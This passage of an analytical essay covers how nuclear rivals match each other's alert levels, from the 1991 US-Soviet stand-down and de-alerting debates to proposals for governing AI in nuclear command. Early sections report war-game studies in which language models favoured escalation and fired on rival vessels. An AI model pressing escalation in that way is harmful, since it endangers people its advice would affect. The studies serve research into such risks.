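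Prompts shaped the results. Payne's briefing described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, so some of the models' statements about using unpredictability as a tool may just repeat their instructions. In the Taiwan game, adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Those priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

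Human players are an imperfect guide too, because nobody dies if they choose badly. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a 2023 war game by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some groups could use a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so games may make the decision too easy, though few real leaders have faced a crisis that severe.

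Companies replace models within months, and it is hard to predict whether the next ones will be more cautious. Researchers can still use them to explore theories without treating them as stand-ins for states. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does this by testing how the number of rivals, their time horizons and their ability to communicate affect how the models play.

Rivals that use similar AI models could also behave alike. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may favour escalation because the literature they learned from discusses it more than de-escalation. If two governments relied on models with the same bias, both might get advice to raise readiness in the same week. Their decisions would then have a common cause, even if each government believed it was responding to the other.

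### What would a direct test look like?

Payne's study comes closest to testing whether rivals raise alert levels together, because two nuclear-armed players responded to each other over many turns. The Taiwan game was better designed to detect a reaction to the rival, because the rival's behavior was set at random.

| Study | Participants | Scale | Could players raise an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
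| Payne | Three models | 21 games | Only through broader nuclear signals |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models | About 380,000 answers | No |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | British public and members of parliament | Three surveys | No |
| RAND, 2020 | Human players | One game | They could make weapons more autonomous |
| Rivera and colleagues | Five models | 150 simulations | Some actions counted as posturing |
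| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts and three models | 48 human teams; 80 simulated games per set-up | No, but they could call up reserves |

A direct test would combine the strengths of the two. Each player would have several levels of readiness to choose from, all short of using a weapon, and higher levels would cost money and increase the risk of accidents. The organisers would decide at random whether the rival raised its alert. They would also decide at random whether the player faced a rival with AI that could track its missiles. Suppose players raised their own alerts this often:

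| | Rival stays low | Rival raises its alert |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tracking | 10% | 30% |
| AI tracking | 20% | 60% |

In this invented example, AI raises the rate from 10% to 20% even when the rival does nothing, which is the common-cause effect. The rival's alert raises the rate by 20 percentage points without AI and by 40 with it, so AI also strengthens matching.

Researchers would need about 140 games in each of the four groups, or roughly 550 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that second effect. Language models could play that many quickly. The 48 expert teams in the Taiwan game would provide only 12 per group, so a test with human players would probably need shorter games or several games per team.

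## How can a cycle of matching alerts be stopped?

In the best-documented case of nuclear rivals changing their readiness in response to each other, both lowered it. In the autumn of 1991, without negotiating a treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union announced within days of each other that they were taking hundreds of missiles off alert.

### The stand-down of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President Bush ordered all American strategic bombers to stand down from alert immediately (Bush, *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, 1991). He gave the same order for the land-based missiles that the United States was due to scrap under START, the treaty he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had signed in July. He also promised to destroy the army's short-range nuclear weapons and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines.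 The next day the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, passed the stand-down order to the crews of 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts*, 1991).

Bush asked the Soviet Union for steps in return, including keeping its mobile missiles in their garrisons and taking its own surplus missiles off alert. He did not make the American steps depend on the Soviet response.

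Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He said that Soviet bombers would not be on combat alert, that their weapons would go into storage, and that tactical nuclear weapons would come off ships and submarines. He also said he would take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert and cut to 5,000 warheads, below the START limit of 6,000.

This is a clear case of matching because Gorbachev was responding to the American stand-down. But the announcements made the changes sound larger than they were. *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991), a declassified assessment from later that month, points out that the Soviet Union had already deactivated some of the 503 missiles. The Soviet Union had never routinely kept armed bombers on alert, and the United States was going to retire its 450 missiles anyway.

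The exchange worked without a treaty partly because each side kept plenty of other missiles ready to fire and would have lost little if the other had cheated. Bush also had reason to expect a good response. According to the National Security Archive, his initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, and he spoke to Gorbachev on the day of the speech. Bush skipped negotiations on short-range weapons because he thought talks would "only perpetuate these systems".

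The two governments also had a shared reason to relax. A coup by Soviet hardliners had failed in August, and Bush said that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat. In Richardson's terms, g had fallen on both sides before either reacted to the other, so the same offer might have achieved much less in 1983.

The initiatives may also have depended on Bush himself. In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early conclude that his personal role is necessary to explain them fully. They think the best explanation comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

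NATO later reduced the readiness of its nuclear-capable fighter aircraft, so that they would need weeks rather than minutes to prepare from 1995, and months from 2002. In 1998 Britain said that its submarine on patrol would need days of notice to fire. Kristensen and McKinzie find that none of these steps proved destabilising, despite earlier warnings. General Colin Powell, the top US military officer, had warned in 1989 that putting nuclear weapons back on ships in a crisis could send an exaggerated signal, but two years later he carried out the order to remove them. However, these steps came at an unusually calm time, and no major crisis has forced the United States to put the weapons back.

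### Would lower readiness cause a race?

The main argument for de-alerting is that American and Russian missiles are on alert largely because of each other. If so, both sides could take them off alert without becoming less safe. The Obama administration considered de-alerting in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review and rejected it, concluding that lower readiness could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

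If two states have each removed the warheads from their missiles and one starts to put them back during a crisis, the other has to do the same or risk being attacked before its own missiles are ready. Whichever finishes first has a brief chance to destroy the other's missiles. Britain raised a similar objection in 1998 to keeping its submarines in port, because sending one to sea during a crisis might look like preparation for war.

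Kristensen and McKinzie answer that a race to raise readiness already exists. Both countries plan to load more warheads, disperse bombers and send out more submarines in a crisis, and a rival could easily take this for preparation to attack. They add that a race lasting three months would be safer than one lasting three hours. Their answer is only partly convincing, because a state that falls behind today still has hundreds of warheads ready to fire. A fully de-alerted state might have none, so it would have more reason to hurry.

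Their stronger reply is that winning the race would not be worth much. They imagine two states that each have ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. One side finishes first and fires two warheads at each of the other's silos, which leaves each missile a 5% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and a single surviving missile could destroy ten cities.

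A 40% chance of losing ten cities should deter a government from striking first if it expects peace by waiting. It might not deter a government that is sure its rival is about to strike, because waiting would probably leave it disarmed and facing the rival's other 80 warheads. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and de-alerting alone does not remove it.

Submarines that can survive a first strike reduce the pressure to match a rival's alert. In 2012 each American submarine on alert carried more than 100 warheads, so a rival that destroyed every silo would still face devastating retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore argues that the United States could take its land-based missiles off alert without waiting for Russia. The submarines need not be on high alert either, as Britain's have shown since 1998.

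This reply fits Russia less well. Russian submarines averaged only about five patrols a year in the decade before 2012, and most of Russia's alert warheads were on land. Even so, Kristensen and McKinzie calculate that about 37 warheads on Russian silo missiles would survive if all forces were off alert and the United States secretly prepared a first strike. Fired at American cities, these could cause more than 115 million casualties.

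Much of the disagreement over de-alerting is about what the weapons are for. If their purpose is to deter an attack, a few dozen surviving weapons may be enough. If the armed forces also have orders to destroy the enemy's missiles before the enemy can use them, forces that take longer to launch cannot carry out those orders. A president who wanted to take missiles off alert would therefore also have to change the war plan.

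### Stages, inspections and secrecy

A staged approach would limit the risk of either country falling behind. Kristensen and McKinzie propose first taking two-thirds of American land-based missiles and one older type of Russian missile off alert. Inspectors would monitor the warheads in central storage, and putting them back would take days to weeks. On 2012 figures, the United States would still have had 660 warheads on alert and Russia 700. The two governments would begin with statements by their presidents and leave a treaty until last.

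The measures that are easiest to verify are also the most likely to cause a race, as Ted Warner, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 1999. If inspectors can confirm that a missile has no warhead, each side can also see the other putting warheads back on. A change to launch procedures would be much less visible, and therefore much harder to verify.

Podvig accepts that trade-off and would give up verification, arguing in a 2005 memo that it keeps de-alerting from being effective. He proposes that a state lower the readiness of part of its force without revealing which part or when. An attacker would have to assume that any missile might be ready. In a crisis, the state could restore full readiness without sending out convoys of warheads, so its rival would see nothing to match. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, if both countries spend half their time at lower alert, the risk of a mistaken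 launch falls by almost half.

In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Podvig suggests starting with a public promise from each country to exclude part of its force from launch on warning. Nobody could enforce or check the promise, but a state that kept it would be less likely to launch by mistake. But a rival that cannot see the change has little reason to feel safer, so secret de-alerting could make false alarms less dangerous without doing much to stop states from matching each other's alerts.

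Partial measures may also achieve less than they seem to. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, finds that cutting the warheads on high alert to about 500 on each side would not reduce the danger, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. Russia would still have the same reason to fire on warning. This counts against the staged plan, at least in its early stages.

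Another option is to leave the missiles as they are and stop planning to fire them quickly. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, want the president to replace the requirement for a prompt response with plans that assume American forces will hold their fire for days or longer. Some forces would stay on alert to give the president time to confirm an attack. American and Russian generals, quoted in Common Dreams (2015), made a similar argument that if both countries gave up launch on warning, there would be "no need to re-alert" and so no race to do so.

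The US government took a small step in this direction in 2013, when the Obama administration's nuclear guidance directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. A rival could not confirm such a change, and a frightened leader could reverse it in a moment. But the United States would give up little by making it, and would not have fewer weapons ready if the rival cheated.

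### After an alert has begun

Once an alert is under way, the quickest way to limit the rival's reaction is to explain the alert to them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban crisis took hours to arrive. A call can help when the caller has an obvious reason for the alert, as Rice did when she spoke to Putin on 11 September 2001. It helps less when the rival suspects a trick, since a government planning a surprise attack would also say it was only taking precautions. The line also has to be secure, as the hoax call during the Mumbai attacks showed.

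Notice works better when it is given in advance, before anyone is frightened. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and in 1989 they added notice of major strategic exercises. A rival can check such a notice against what its own sensors detect. The notice still has to reach the people monitoring those sensors. Norway announced its 1995 research rocket in advance, but the message reportedly never reached the Russian radar crews.

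That incident led to a more ambitious plan in 1998, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange early-warning data and to consider a joint centre where officers from both countries could compare it. Brown and Lewis report that the centre never opened, and that the Obama administration later tried to revive the idea with little success.

A government can also declare limits on its own alert. It might announce that it will disperse 20 launchers, keep its bombers unloaded and end the alert on a set date. A rival could check the launchers and perhaps the bombers by satellite, but not whether missiles in closed shelters had warheads. Leaders would also need to know exactly what their forces would do in response to their orders, because a government that accidentally broke its declared limits might frighten its rival more than if it had declared none. In 1960, US Defense Secretary Thomas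 Gates wanted a quiet alert, but his order led to a worldwide one.

The simplest way to stop the cycle is for one state not to match its rival's alert. Governments held back at least partly in 1962, 1973, 1983 and 2022, without needing an agreement. Restraint is easiest for a state whose forces could survive an attack, but it is risky because the rival may be aggressive rather than frightened. A state unsure of its rival's motives can compromise by making its weapons harder to destroy but no quicker to fire, for example by sending another submarine to sea.

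The method Bush used in 1991 might also help end a crisis alert. One side could recall some of its bombers, say exactly what it wanted the other to recall, and wait a few days before deciding what to do next. A small first step like this might have shortened the three weeks that both sides stayed on alert after Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba.

### Proposals for AI

The main proposals for AI would each deal with a different reason for raising readiness.

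| Measure | Route to higher alert it could close | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | Fear that a machine will launch without an order | Probably not |
| Fail-safe reviews | False alarms, AI errors and cyber weaknesses in a state's own systems | Only what the state chose to share |
| Restraint in tracking submarines | Fear of losing a second-strike capability | Some ship movements, but not the analysis of data |
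| Exchanges on AI in early warning | False alarms and misread launches | Launch data, but not most claims about software |

Most proposals to keep nuclear decisions under human control are modelled on the joint American and Chinese statement of 2024. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states, or having each leader make a separate statement if a joint one is too difficult. Congress also declared, in the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

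Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are not binding. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) notes that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear use, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that states may have no way to verify human control in each other's forces. An inspector could watch an officer turn a key, but could not rule out software that would bypass the officer later.

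A pledge to keep humans in control also does not stop a state from tracking its rival's launchers. Even a rival that fully believed the pledge would still have the same reason to disperse its launchers or plan to fire them early.

A pledge of human control is easy to make because it rules out something that few governments seem to want and leaves their readiness unchanged. The United States and Russia made a similar promise in 1994, when they agreed to aim their missiles at the open ocean in peacetime. US Strategic Command accepted this because crews could load the real targets again within minutes. The agreement would make an accidental launch less deadly, but it left the missiles on alert.

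In a fail-safe review, independent experts look for ways a state's nuclear systems could cause an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one in December 1990, and the panel reported in 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and could be tested adequately, but both assumptions may be wrong for systems that use AI.

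The reviewers would have to look well beyond the launch system. AI already helps with intelligence analysis and targeting, and an error there could shape what a leader believes in a crisis. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that feed into nuclear options. Such a rule might have helped in the 2026 case of the Chinese ship, when an AI error spread as an ordinary intelligence report. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the software with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, because such people are more likely to trust a wrong answer.

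Unlike most arms control, these reviews need no agreement or inspectors, because a state that finds and fixes a fault is safer whether or not its rival does the same. But the reviews give a rival no reason to lower its own readiness unless it hears about the results. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Three Steps to Avert an Accidental Nuclear War*, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn suggest sharing some findings about cyber weaknesses with other nuclear powers. Governments would probably share only general lessons, since details could help an attacker find weaknesses.

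Rivals could agree not to track each other's missile submarines, or to keep submarine-hunting ships and underwater drones out of certain waters. Shanahan considers such tracking especially destabilising, and limiting it would most directly address the fear that AI could make retaliation impossible. No nuclear rivals have publicly agreed to anything like this.

A limit on tracking missile submarines would be hard to negotiate and harder to check. Navies use the same sensors to find missile submarines and the attack submarines that threaten their ships, and few would give up those sensors. A state might notice ships or drones in a forbidden area, but it could not see whether its rival was running better software on old recordings. A promise to keep submarines far from a rival's coast would give leaders more time to decide, but the rival could check it only by finding the submarines, which would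 make them less safe.

States can protect their nuclear forces without an agreement by making submarines quieter or building better decoys for mobile launchers. This reduces the fear that leads them to raise alert levels and makes it easier not to match a rival's alert. It could lead to a long contest between hiding weapons and finding them, but a quieter submarine should alarm a rival less than a missile that is ready to fire.

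Talks about AI in early warning could help both sides avoid mistakes. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. AI could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor. But Messmer points out that there is little data from real nuclear crises to train such systems on.

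States could exchange examples of past false alarms, explain how they test their software and agree that no AI assessment should reach a leader without the sensor readings behind it. Each side can often check shared data on a missile launch against data from its own satellites. But it would have to take most claims about the other's software on trust, and neither side would want to reveal enough for the other to learn how to fool its system.

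Better warning systems might do harm. In his 2005 memo, Podvig argued that repairing Russia's warning system would probably increase the risk of an accidental launch. A leader who trusts the system more may be more willing to act on its warnings, and AI could have the same effect. An exchange on early warning would therefore be safer if both sides also agreed to use the minutes that AI saves to check warnings rather than to fire sooner.
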